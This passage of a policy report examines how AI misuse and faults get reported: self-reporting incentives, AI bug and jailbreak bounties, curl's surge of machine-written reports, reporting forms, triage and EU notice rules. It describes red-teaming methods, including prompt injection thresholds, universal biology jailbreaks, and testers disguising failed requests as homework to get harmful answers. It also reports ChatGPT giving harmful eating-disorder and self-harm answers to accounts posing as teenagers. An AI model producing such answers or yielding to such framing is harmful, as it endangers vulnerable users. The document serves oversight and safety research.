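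This arrangement helps the authorities learn about confusing procedures and near misses, but they can't use it to decide which pilots to discipline. It also lacks the kind of evidence the Audit Policy has. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by US government auditors that, almost 30 years after the arrangement began, the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring its effectiveness.

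The Criminal Division of the US Department of Justice says in the May 2025 version of its policy that it will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A report doesn't qualify if the government was already about to find out. The company must also give up its profits from the offence, much as the EPA makes companies pay back what they saved.

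A company that reports in good faith but narrowly misses these conditions can still avoid prosecution through an agreement, with a fine 75% below the bottom of the usual range. Companies cannot enforce the policy in court, but it lets them predict how they will be treated much more precisely than a general statement that honesty will count in their favour.

### What would make AI users report themselves

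Anonymous consumers who deliberately break the rules have almost no reason to confess. They lose little if the provider bans them, because they can open another account or use another company's model. If they have committed a crime, the provider can't promise that the police will be lenient, and a confession would be evidence against them. Someone running an open-weight model at home has even less to gain.

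Identity checks could give users more reason to report themselves by preventing banned users from simply opening new accounts. In the earlier example, the cost of a ban would rise from $5 back to $200, and the threshold from 50 cents to $20. But users would still have to think detection was reasonably likely before they reported themselves, and everyone else would have to give up some privacy, which seems hard to justify for a few confessions.

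People who make honest mistakes are better candidates for self-reporting. A student might use a model to test a website's security and then learn that the owner never gave permission. She has nothing to gain from continuing and might want to warn the owner. Her report could show the provider that its rule was unclear or that the model should have asked about permission. Banning her would be a poor response, and even a small chance of a ban might stop her from reporting. The pilots' scheme suits her case well because it protects only people who broke a rule unintentionally.

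Business customers have the most to lose, because a company can't easily replace its account if its product depends on a particular model and the contract is in the company's name. Its employees, customers or competitors may also reveal a violation that the provider would never have found.

When the provider promises nothing about the penalty, a customer has to judge whether confessing makes suspension more or less likely. Suppose a suspension would cost the recruitment company $500,000 and the company thinks there is a 5% chance that Anthropic will discover the missing review step. Staying silent then costs $25,000 on average. If the company believes that reporting itself would bring a 20% chance of the same suspension, reporting costs $100,000 on average, so it keeps quiet. It would report only if it thought the chance of suspension after a confession was below 5%.

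The company would also have to consider that rejected applicants might sue and regulators might investigate. A provider's leniency can't protect it from either, but an early report might limit the damage if it helps the company find and reconsider the affected applications.

Providers don't promise leniency on their reporting pages, and Anthropic's power to suspend customers under its commercial terms has no stated exception for those who come forward. Providers may be lenient in individual cases, but a customer can't count on that. Some bug bounties include safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who test a system and report in good faith, but these cover authorised testing and would not help the recruitment company.

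A provider could offer businesses something closer to the Audit Policy. It might promise not to suspend a customer for a first, unintended violation that the customer reports within 21 days and corrects, provided nobody has suffered serious harm. It could still make the customer repay any savings from skipping a required safeguard. The EPA's experience suggests that such a promise would mostly attract reports of minor violations, so a provider should keep checking companies that report small problems rather than assume they are safe.

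Self-reports would be most useful for violations that a provider can't see in its own data. A classifier may catch a business that asks for malware, but it can't detect whether a qualified person reviewed a job application after the model ranked it. But customers have the least reason to report violations that are hard to detect, even if the provider offers leniency. A provider that wants to hear about missing human reviews would also have to audit a few customers, or ask them for records, so that customers who don't report violations might be caught.

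### Asking for permission first

Anthropic has verification programmes for people whose legitimate work its safeguards might otherwise block, such as security professionals who test systems for weaknesses. Applicants identify themselves and explain in advance what they want to do. If Anthropic approves, the work it permits isn't a violation, so they have nothing to report.

A verification programme is closer to a licence than to the early confession Kaplow and Shavell mention, in which people could in principle pay the smaller penalty before committing a harmful act. Through the programme, Anthropic can tell a hospital's security team from an attacker before either has done anything, whereas leniency encourages people to reveal violations they have already committed. The programme doesn't uncover old violations, and an attacker can lie on the application, so Anthropic still has to check applicants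 and monitor how they use their access.

Declaring a purpose in advance can save enforcement effort that a later confession would not. A classifier has to read the prompts either way, but staff may spend less time investigating an account's alerts if they know it belongs to an approved security team. Verification also gives users an approval that they could lose and couldn't replace by opening a new $5 account. A security professional who accidentally tests the wrong company's system might therefore be more willing to report the mistake if Anthropic promised not to withdraw that approval for an honest error.

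## Paying outsiders to report: bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of faults, so it doesn't rely on goodwill or a fear of getting caught. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. Most of that was for faults in ordinary software, but AI companies now also run bounties for faults in their models and safeguards.

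A bounty hunter looks for faults deliberately, usually has the skill to recognise one, and earns money by reporting it, unlike a ChatGPT user who comes across a dangerous answer by chance. Hunters also report weaknesses in a system rather than a person's conduct.

### From a finding to a payment

One example is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has about 30 billion installations, in everything from phones to kitchen equipment. A hunter who suspected a security flaw in curl reported it privately through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others.

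Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how the curl project handled reports. One of seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour. The team then spent a few hours to several days checking the claim, and dismissed most reports. If the flaw was real, the maintainers and the hunter agreed on its severity and worked out a first patch. The project eventually published the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and paid the hunter.

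Companies only pay for faults they can confirm. Anthropic's security bounty does not reward reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce the issue. Faults in AI models are harder to reproduce because the same prompt can produce different results. OpenAI (2026) therefore requires prompt injection attacks to work at least half the time. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email.

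A threshold like this spares staff from chasing flukes, but it also excludes some serious faults. If an attack works only 10% of the time and a criminal sends it to 10,000 agents, it will still hijack about 1,000 of them.

For jailbreaks, a company can define in advance what counts as success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Both sides could tell whether an attempt had succeeded, so there was little to dispute.

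### What AI companies pay for

The main programmes cover quite different faults:

| Programme | Faults in scope | Top reward | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | None stated | Security researchers, through HackerOne |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks of biology safeguards | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
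| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked proprietary information, ways around bans | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | Conventional security holes in products and infrastructure | $100,000 | Public |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Public |

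Anthropic has changed its bounty for model safeguards several times. In an early round, it gave invited testers access to unreleased safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as chemical or biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The newer programme for Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, and its announcement doesn't mention payment.

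In that announcement, Anthropic also proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for judging how serious a cyber jailbreak is. Reviewers score how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn the technique. If it adds nothing to existing tools, reviewers stop there and rate it 0.

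Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been very dangerous, but finding it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. A hunter who spends months on a jailbreak may therefore find that it has become less serious because other tools have improved.

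OpenAI raised the reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026, when it turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). The maximum reward in its public safety bounty is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, for severe, consistently reproducible issues reported with a clear recommendation for fixing them. The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks but covers ways of getting around suspensions and bans.

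The security bounty is separate and covers security flaws that any online company might have. In 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced an increase in the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000.

Google's AI bug bounty program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack are in scope. Google probably pays based on what an attack achieves, not the method used. It would then pay for an attack that deletes a victim's files, but not for a hidden instruction that only makes Gemini write something offensive.

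### What the programmes have found

Anthropic's most informative results come from early tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which check prompts and answers against a written list of what the model may discuss. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to find a single jailbreak that would work on all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests.

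Anthropic then adjusted the system to refuse less and opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four participants got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid those four a total of $55,000 and the other 335 nothing, an average of about $15 per hour of work across all participants.

All 183 people in the first test failed, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each of them had a 1.6% chance of success, there would still be a 5% chance that everyone failed. At that rate, about 160 of 10,000 equally skilled attackers would succeed. Real attackers could also be more skilled or more patient, and might care more about getting a single dangerous answer than about finding a technique that works on ten questions.

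OpenAI's announcement of the ongoing bio bounty gives no results from the earlier rounds. Google publishes totals, and they vary widely with who takes part:

| Google programme or event | Reports | Paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, 2024 | About 150 | $55,000 | $370 |
| AI event, Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Cloud event, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1.6 million | $12,300 |
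| Las Vegas event, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Mexico City event (AI, Android and cloud) | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

The 2024 figures are from MediaPost, which adds that one in six reports led to important improvements. That would be about 25 improvements at roughly $2,200 each. The other figures are from Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The averages divide payments by all reports filed, including any that earned nothing.

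At the Tokyo event, Google paid about 15 times as much per report as its ordinary AI programme had the year before. Google invites the participants to these events, so they are probably more skilled than the average bug hunter, and it may also have offered higher rewards. Between 2023 and October 2025, Google paid a little over $430,000 for reports of AI faults. If that figure includes the Tokyo event, most of the money went to a few invited people in a single month.

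### What makes a bounty productive

Offering more money seems to attract few additional reports. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to estimate that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to the reward is between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the reward would bring in only about 7% to 15% more valid reports. They also found that older programmes receive fewer valid reports, presumably because hunters have already found the easy faults.

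Their estimate comes from ordinary software, where many hunters enjoy the work or want to learn. It may not apply to raising the reward for a biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, since finding one requires rare skills and possibly weeks of effort. Google's total payments rose by about 45% in 2025 while the number of people it paid rose by 13%, but this doesn't show the effect of higher rewards, because hunters may have found more serious faults or the events may have accounted for much of the increase.

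More participants can help, but with diminishing returns. Suppose each hunter has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others, and only the first to do so wins $25,000:

| Hunters | Chance that anyone succeeds | Average winnings per hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | $1,000 |
| 20 | 64% | $800 |
| 40 | 87% | $540 |

The company benefits from every extra hunter, while each hunter would prefer less competition. Few professionals would give up a month's work for an average of $540. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found a similar tension in real programmes. Each hunter could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, so companies kept needing new hunters with different skills. But hunters had a strong incentive to leave for newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs were still available.

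The table also assumes that hunters work independently. If they all use the same AI model to look for faults, they will tend to find the same ones, and the fortieth hunter will add less than the table suggests. curl already receives detailed duplicate reports that Stenberg thinks people couldn't have written without AI.

Akgul and colleagues surveyed bug hunters about what attracts and deters them, and interviewed 24, for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023). Rewards and opportunities to learn were the most important benefits, and scope mattered most when hunters chose between programmes. Their biggest complaints were about communication, including companies that didn't respond and disputes over reports.

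AI bounties leave plenty of room for such disputes. OpenAI keeps discretion over whether to pay for a safety report and how much. A hunter who spends a week documenting a harmful agent can't be sure OpenAI will consider the harm "material". The five-question biology test is much more predictable, though OpenAI still decides whether to pay for a partial success.

### Bias and other harms without a pass mark

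In 2021, Twitter ran a bounty contest to find bias in its photo-cropping algorithm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, earned $3,500 for showing that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Kulynych generated variations of the same face and checked how the algorithm's score changed. Twitter had released the code, and the algorithm gave each part of an image a numerical score, so anyone could repeat the test.

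A chatbot's bias is much harder to prove with a single example. Suppose someone believes that a model recommends women for interview less often than equally qualified men. If the model's true rates are 45% for women and 50% for men, a bounty hunter would need roughly 1,600 answers for each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The provider would have to repeat much of this work to confirm the result, and could still argue that the test CVs were unrealistic.

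Bounty hunters and the company may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Everyone at OpenAI presumably agrees that a model shouldn't answer the company's five biosafety questions, but people disagree about how a model should describe an abortion law, or when a joke about an ethnic group becomes harmful. A hunter can't know in advance whether the company will share their view, so the work is a bad financial risk.

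Google excludes content issues from its bounty. It says a reward programme is the wrong format for them and asks people to report them through the buttons in its products. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or get it to reveal information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

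The painkiller answer from the beginning of this report would be a borderline case under that last rule, because it could kill someone but "give better medical advice" is hardly a specific remedy. The person who spots it will most likely press thumbs-down and receive no payment, so many of the harms ordinary users face are left to the unpaid channels.

Companies could still pay for this kind of evidence, for example by offering a prize for the best study of a stated question, such as whether a model treats job applicants equally. A prize would reward careful measurement without requiring a pass mark for every answer. Judges would have to compare the entries, as Twitter's did, and the company would have to accept that the conclusion might be unwelcome.

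### When testing breaks the rules

Anthropic prohibits unauthorised jailbreaking, so someone who reports a jailbreak may also be reporting their own violation. Suppose a university researcher accidentally finds a phrase that bypasses a model's safeguards. To write a useful report, the researcher has to try the phrase several more times, and each attempt may be another violation that the report documents.

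In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for safety researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent institutions, such as universities, decide which researchers deserve access, or offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend.

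Researchers need protection from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, because automated enforcement works faster than lawyers do. A classifier can flag 20 attempts to extract weapons information, but it can't detect that the person plans to report them. Even if the company never considers suing, the researcher could lose an account that contains months of work. For a freelance security tester, losing the account may be a more realistic fear than being sued.

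Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and a study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not count as security research.

So far, AI companies have mostly protected the people they invite. Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted test the model through a dedicated programme. Anthropic gave testers a controlled environment in its early bounty. Participants in its security programme must open accounts with a HackerOne email address, which makes it easier to tell them apart from attackers. These arrangements resemble the verification programmes in the previous section, because testers get permission before they test.

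Admission to a programme doesn't help someone who finds a fault before looking for the rules. It also covers only the faults the company has asked about. The campaigners who posed as a 13-year-old were testing how ChatGPT handled self-harm and eating disorders, and none of the bounties in the table above specifically invites people to test those subjects.

OpenAI's bio bounty requires invited hunters to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes sense because a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's scale also scores a technique lower if a trusted reporter keeps it secret than if it is public. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company fixed the fault or dismissed it unfairly. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to publish the number of attempts, successes and fixes, but not the prompts.

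Safeguards can also get in the way of bounty work elsewhere. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block high-risk activities including hacking, penetration testing and bug bounties, because a model can't easily distinguish an authorised tester from a criminal. Anthropic says it will keep blocking them until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are trustworthy.

### The flood of machine-written reports

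curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026. Since April 2019, the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 for each. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions had described a real vulnerability. In 2025, the share fell below 5% as people sent in reports that AI had partly or wholly made up.

These figures help explain why people sent so many reports. With a 5% chance of earning $1,150, the average submission was worth about $57. A report invented by a chatbot was worth much less, but it took almost no effort to produce, and the maintainers had to check it. Stenberg wrote that the false reports took a serious mental toll, and he dropped the rewards to remove the incentive to send them.

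The maintainers had tried gentler measures first. According to LWN, Stenberg added a question about whether the reporter had used AI, and people stopped answering it honestly after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Others suggested an entry fee, but Stenberg thought it would create extra work, particularly with international payments, and would put off some people with real findings.

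Submissions fell sharply after the bounty ended, though curl also moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes how, by April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but almost none were junk and the share that were real vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%.

Better AI models probably explain more of the improvement in report quality than the end of curl's payments does. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, and they had not all just cancelled a bounty. Money also can't fully explain the earlier flood of reports, since HackerOne's data showed no similar rise in 2025 at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid rewards. Stenberg still suspects that money was a big part of curl's problem, and the immediate drop in reports after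 the payments ended fits that view.

Google's experience looks like the opposite of curl's. In March 2026 it warned about a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In October it stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which pays $100 to $31,337. Google said the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The pause lasts until 2027, and Google's other bounties remain open.

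That same month, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI, and that they were typically accurate. The contrast may be because Google still paid for reports and curl didn't. Google and curl may also define a good report differently. Many of the reports to curl describe a real bug that isn't a security problem. If Google counts such reports as invalid, about 85% of the reports curl received in the spring would be invalid by Google's standard.

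Accurate reports have been more work for curl than false ones. In September 2025, the project received three or four reports a week. At a confirmation rate of 5%, that meant a real vulnerability about every six weeks. By mid-2026, it received more than one a day. If 15% were real, that meant about one vulnerability a week, each needing a patch, an investigation of when the flaw appeared and a detailed public notice.

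Since October 26, 2026, curl's maintainers have required anyone reporting a vulnerability of low or medium severity to post it publicly rather than privately, so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit such flaws. The maintainers accepted the risk because they were close to the limit of what they could handle, and because over 90% of submissions in recent years were clearly below high severity.

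Software owners may soon need fewer outside hunters for routine flaws. curl enrolled in a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects, and on November 5 it received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic rated one of them medium and the rest low, and that the email also included 23 ordinary bugs. Other people with good models would probably have found these flaws eventually. Finding flaws now takes little effort, but deciding which ones matter and fixing them still takes scarce human time.

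AI companies running jailbreak bounties can filter reports more easily than curl can, because a computer can run a submitted prompt against the model 100 times and discard it if it never works, before anyone reads the explanation. An expert still has to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Reports about harmful agents are harder to filter because the bounty hunter may have set up an elaborate situation that no real user would encounter, much like the strange combinations of options that AI models now try on curl.

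### Finding the fault but not the person exploiting it

One bounty report can prevent many violations. If a jailbreak works for 500 people and a hunter reports it, the provider can block all 500 by improving the safeguard. This has a major advantage over third-party reports, because nobody needs to have witnessed the private conversations. However, Anthropic's severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a basic capability of the model and take a long time to patch.

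The bounty hunter doesn't know who else has used the technique. The provider may be able to find some of these users by searching its records for the same pattern, but this is proactive detection, and it works only if the provider kept the conversations. An attacker who has discovered the same jailbreak has little reason to report it if using it is worth more than $50,000, or if a report would draw attention to an earlier crime.

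Much misuse doesn't require a faulty safeguard either. A fraudster's request for a polite message from a bank's security team looks the same as a request from the bank. At the recruitment company that rejected applicants without human review, the model did what the company asked, so a bounty hunter testing the model would have found nothing to report.

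## What happens to a report after it is sent

A bounty hunter's report goes to people who have agreed to check it and may pay for it. Ordinary users have no such agreement with the provider, and their reports can fail at several points after they are sent. Once the visitor who found the fake-bank chatbot in OpenAI's store reports it, OpenAI still has to get the report to the right team, understand it, make a decision and reply.

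### Reaching the right team

The visitor first has to choose what to report. OpenAI says its Android app has separate options for reporting a custom chatbot and for reporting the user's conversation with it. If the visitor reports the conversation, a reviewer may treat the scam message as a single bad answer, and the chatbot could stay in the store. If the bank complains about the use of its name or logo, OpenAI directs it to a separate trademark form.

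This report also describes two problems. The chatbot's owner broke the usage policy, and OpenAI's model agreed to write the scam. One team can remove the chatbot, but only the people who work on the model can make it refuse such requests. If the report reaches only one of these teams, it won't help fix the other problem unless someone passes it on.

Professionals have trouble finding the right channel too. For the FLARE-AI study of 2026, Longpre and colleagues talked to researchers who look for faults in AI systems, and many didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

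Language can be another obstacle. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI asks people to write to it in English. If they can't, it uses internal translation tools and replies in English. A Polish customer might recognise a fake bank message by one slightly wrong phrase, and a translation could easily hide the mistake.

### Evidence that goes missing

A reviewer needs a dated transcript of what the visitor saw, because the chatbot may answer differently the next time, its owner may have edited its instructions, or OpenAI may have replaced the underlying model. Without the transcript, a reviewer might open the chatbot, get a harmless answer and close the report.

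Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it, and where the person was, since laws differ between countries. Someone who reports that "Claude" gave a dangerous answer could mean any of several models, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

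The study compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and groups that collect AI incidents. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They used the results to design FLARE-AI, a single form that can send one report to many recipients. The table shows eight of the 12 systems, with FLARE-AI for comparison:

| System | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports |
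|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bug bounty | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| OpenAI, Report Content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No |
| Anthropic, security reports | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| Google, AI bug bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a security database | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
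| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

OpenAI's Report Content form, the one most relevant to ordinary users, has about twice as many fields as the company's bug bounty form but covers fewer kinds of information.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The visitor to the fake-bank chatbot may not mind giving a name, but an employee reporting a colleague probably would. However, staff can't write back to an anonymous reporter to ask for a missing detail.

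### Short forms and long forms

People who report faults want a simple form, while the staff who receive the reports want enough detail to act on them. Suppose 1,000 people notice a fault. If the form is short, 300 of them complete it and 20% of their reports include enough detail, so the provider gets 60 usable reports. If the form is long, only 50 complete it, but 80% of their reports are usable, which makes 40. The short form produces more usable reports, but staff have to read 300 reports to find them, compared with 50 for the long form.

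FLARE-AI tries to avoid this choice by showing people only the questions that apply to them. It begins with three:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions on the FLARE-AI form determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and people who know more can fill in up to 30. The person reporting can then download the report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to developers, security agencies and incident databases of their choice. The report is in a format that software can read, so recipients can sort it automatically.

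A single form that sends a report to several companies would help most with faults that affect all of them. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models currently has to find and complete five forms, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors. But a mistaken report sent to all five would waste five teams' time. Given curl's experience with machine-written reports, making it easy to send reports in bulk could create a serious triage problem.

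Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage. Security researchers tried early versions of it using real flaws they had found, and pointed out confusing terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option. That option matters even more for ordinary users, who often can't tell which version of a model they are using.

A provider's own report button can avoid much of the trade-off, because the provider already knows which model produced the answer and when. The button could attach those details automatically and ask the user only what was wrong. FLARE-AI seems better suited to researchers and to people who don't know which company to contact.

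### Evidence that is illegal to keep

It is normally good advice to attach a screenshot to a report. But if a model generates a sexual image of a child, keeping or sending a copy may be a crime, even if the user does so only to report it.

Longpre and colleagues found guidance on child sexual abuse material in only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, though Google's bug bounty directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content. When a user indicates that a report involves child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and shows which authorities to contact.

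An in-product report could be safer here too, since the provider may already hold the image and the user wouldn't have to download it. The developer has no copy when a model runs on a user's own computer, so the user needs clear instructions before collecting any evidence.

### Triage and the decision

OpenAI uses automated systems and a trained team to review reports, according to its guide to how it identifies problematic content. A report in the wrong category can still succeed because OpenAI acts on the violation its reviewers find, according to its 2025 transparency report. The figures in that document, however, count each notice under the category the reporter chose. If the visitor reports the fake-bank chatbot as harassment, OpenAI may remove it for fraud and still count the notice under harassment.

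In its account of moderation in 2024, OpenAI said it first checked reported content against its own policies. It considered the law only if the content broke none of those policies and someone had alleged that it was illegal. This order makes sense for the fake bank, because reviewers can recognise a scam without working out which country's fraud law applies.

The company can then warn the chatbot's creator, stop others from using the chatbot, or close the creator's account. OpenAI says it considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones.

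The list of possible actions is less useful for output reports, because nearly everything on it restricts a user or removes public content. Neither would stop the model from recommending the same dangerous painkiller dose to someone else. One exception is that OpenAI's Model Quality team may review websites reported as unreliable and apply filters so that ChatGPT relies on them less. For most other harmful answers, a reviewer who agrees with the user still has to persuade another team to change the model or its safeguards.

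### Replies and appeals

OpenAI says it will tell people, "as appropriate", whether it acted on their report. According to OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026), it aims to finish reviewing reports within ten business days and follows up only if it needs more information or has something to add. The visitor could therefore correctly report the fake bank and never hear that it was removed. Many children already believe that platforms don't respond to reports, and not hearing back gives them no reason to change their minds.

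The chatbot's creator has a clearer right to respond than the person who reported it. OpenAI may explain its decision to the creator, who can appeal. In 2024, a human reviewed appeals from users whose accounts OpenAI had closed. The creator of the fake bank chatbot might claim that it was for training staff to recognise fraud. The person who reported it may know that the chatbot's description said nothing about training, but OpenAI's general description of appeals does not mention asking them.

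That description also includes no appeal for someone whose report OpenAI has rejected. In the EU, Article 20 of the DSA gives people who submitted a notice a right to challenge the decision if the service counts as an online platform. Elsewhere, they may be able to go to a regulator next. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* says users can report illegal content and certain kinds of abuse directly to eSafety.

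### Twenty reports and one reply

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also used its 20 reports to test whether OpenAI replies. On September 16, 2025, its researchers used their 13-year-old's account, in the name of "Mimi" from Dublin, to hold two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation.

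The next day, the researchers submitted the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's web form and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days. The reply didn't identify which report it was about, address the harmful answer or offer a next step.

OpenAI tells people on its current form that they should receive confirmation that their report has arrived. By that standard, 19 missing replies are a clear failure, even if staff read every report. A worried teenager who got no reply couldn't tell whether anyone had seen their report.

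The result is weaker evidence of how often OpenAI replies to users in general. If the 20 reports were independent, one reply would be consistent with a true reply rate between about 0.1% and 25%. But they all came from one account and concerned two conversations, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single case and answered once. OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly explained the missing replies.

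The test also couldn't show whether OpenAI had fixed anything. Two weeks is about the ten business days OpenAI now aims for in the UK, so some reviews could have continued after the researchers stopped watching. Reviewers may also have decided that some answers were acceptable because of the presentation, and OpenAI closes a report without further action if it finds no violation.

Later research suggests that the underlying problem persisted. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes a study in which the same organisation tested ChatGPT using four accounts set up as belonging to 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 41% of 120 initial prompts. The share rose to 82% after researchers disguised the requests that had failed, for example as homework. They obtained a 500-calorie meal plan and a goodbye note to parents, both similar to answers in the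 2025 reports.

OpenAI hadn't eliminated these faults, but it may have made them less common. We can't tell by comparing the two studies, because they measured different things. The later study tested ChatGPT's answers and its alerts to parents, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had become better at replying to reports.

A better test would start with 100 prompts that produce harmful answers. Researchers could report 50 of them, chosen at random, and try all 100 again three months later. If the reported faults disappeared more often than the others, that would be good evidence that reporting helped. The prompts would have to be quite different from each other, because one improvement could fix several similar faults.

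### What counts as legal knowledge

In the EU, a company that hosts other people's content is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as Crowell's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024) explains. A user's report can make the company aware of the material, and the company then has to act promptly to keep this protection.

Article 16 of the DSA, which has applied since February 17, 2024, requires hosting services to accept notices of illegal content. A notice should explain why the material is illegal, say where to find it, and state that the reporter believes this in good faith. It should also include the reporter's name and email address, unless it concerns certain sexual offences against children. This exception is presumably why Mistral waives those details for child sexual abuse material.

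Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a notice gives the company legal knowledge only if a diligent provider could identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A link to the fake-bank chatbot with a copy of its scam messages would probably be enough. A claim that a chatbot has defamed a businessman might not be, because a reviewer would have to find out whether the statement was true and which defences applied.

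The company must confirm receipt of a notice without undue delay if the reporter gave contact details. It must also tell the reporter its decision and how to challenge it. These duties concern illegal content, and much of what the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported may have been harmful but legal, so the missing replies don't prove that OpenAI broke Article 16.

### Why the rules fit chatbots poorly

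Under Article 16, a notice gives the provider legal knowledge of only the specific item it reports. That works for the fake bank, because removing the chatbot solves the problem. But if someone reports an illegal answer in a private conversation, deleting it doesn't stop the model from giving a similar answer to the next person who asks the same question.

The protection from liability was also meant for companies that store other people's material. European courts have asked whether a company played a "neutral" or an "active" role, according to *Platform responsibility in the European Union*. OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers, so it would be hard to argue that OpenAI merely stores them. If the protection doesn't cover those answers, OpenAI can't lose it because a user reports one.

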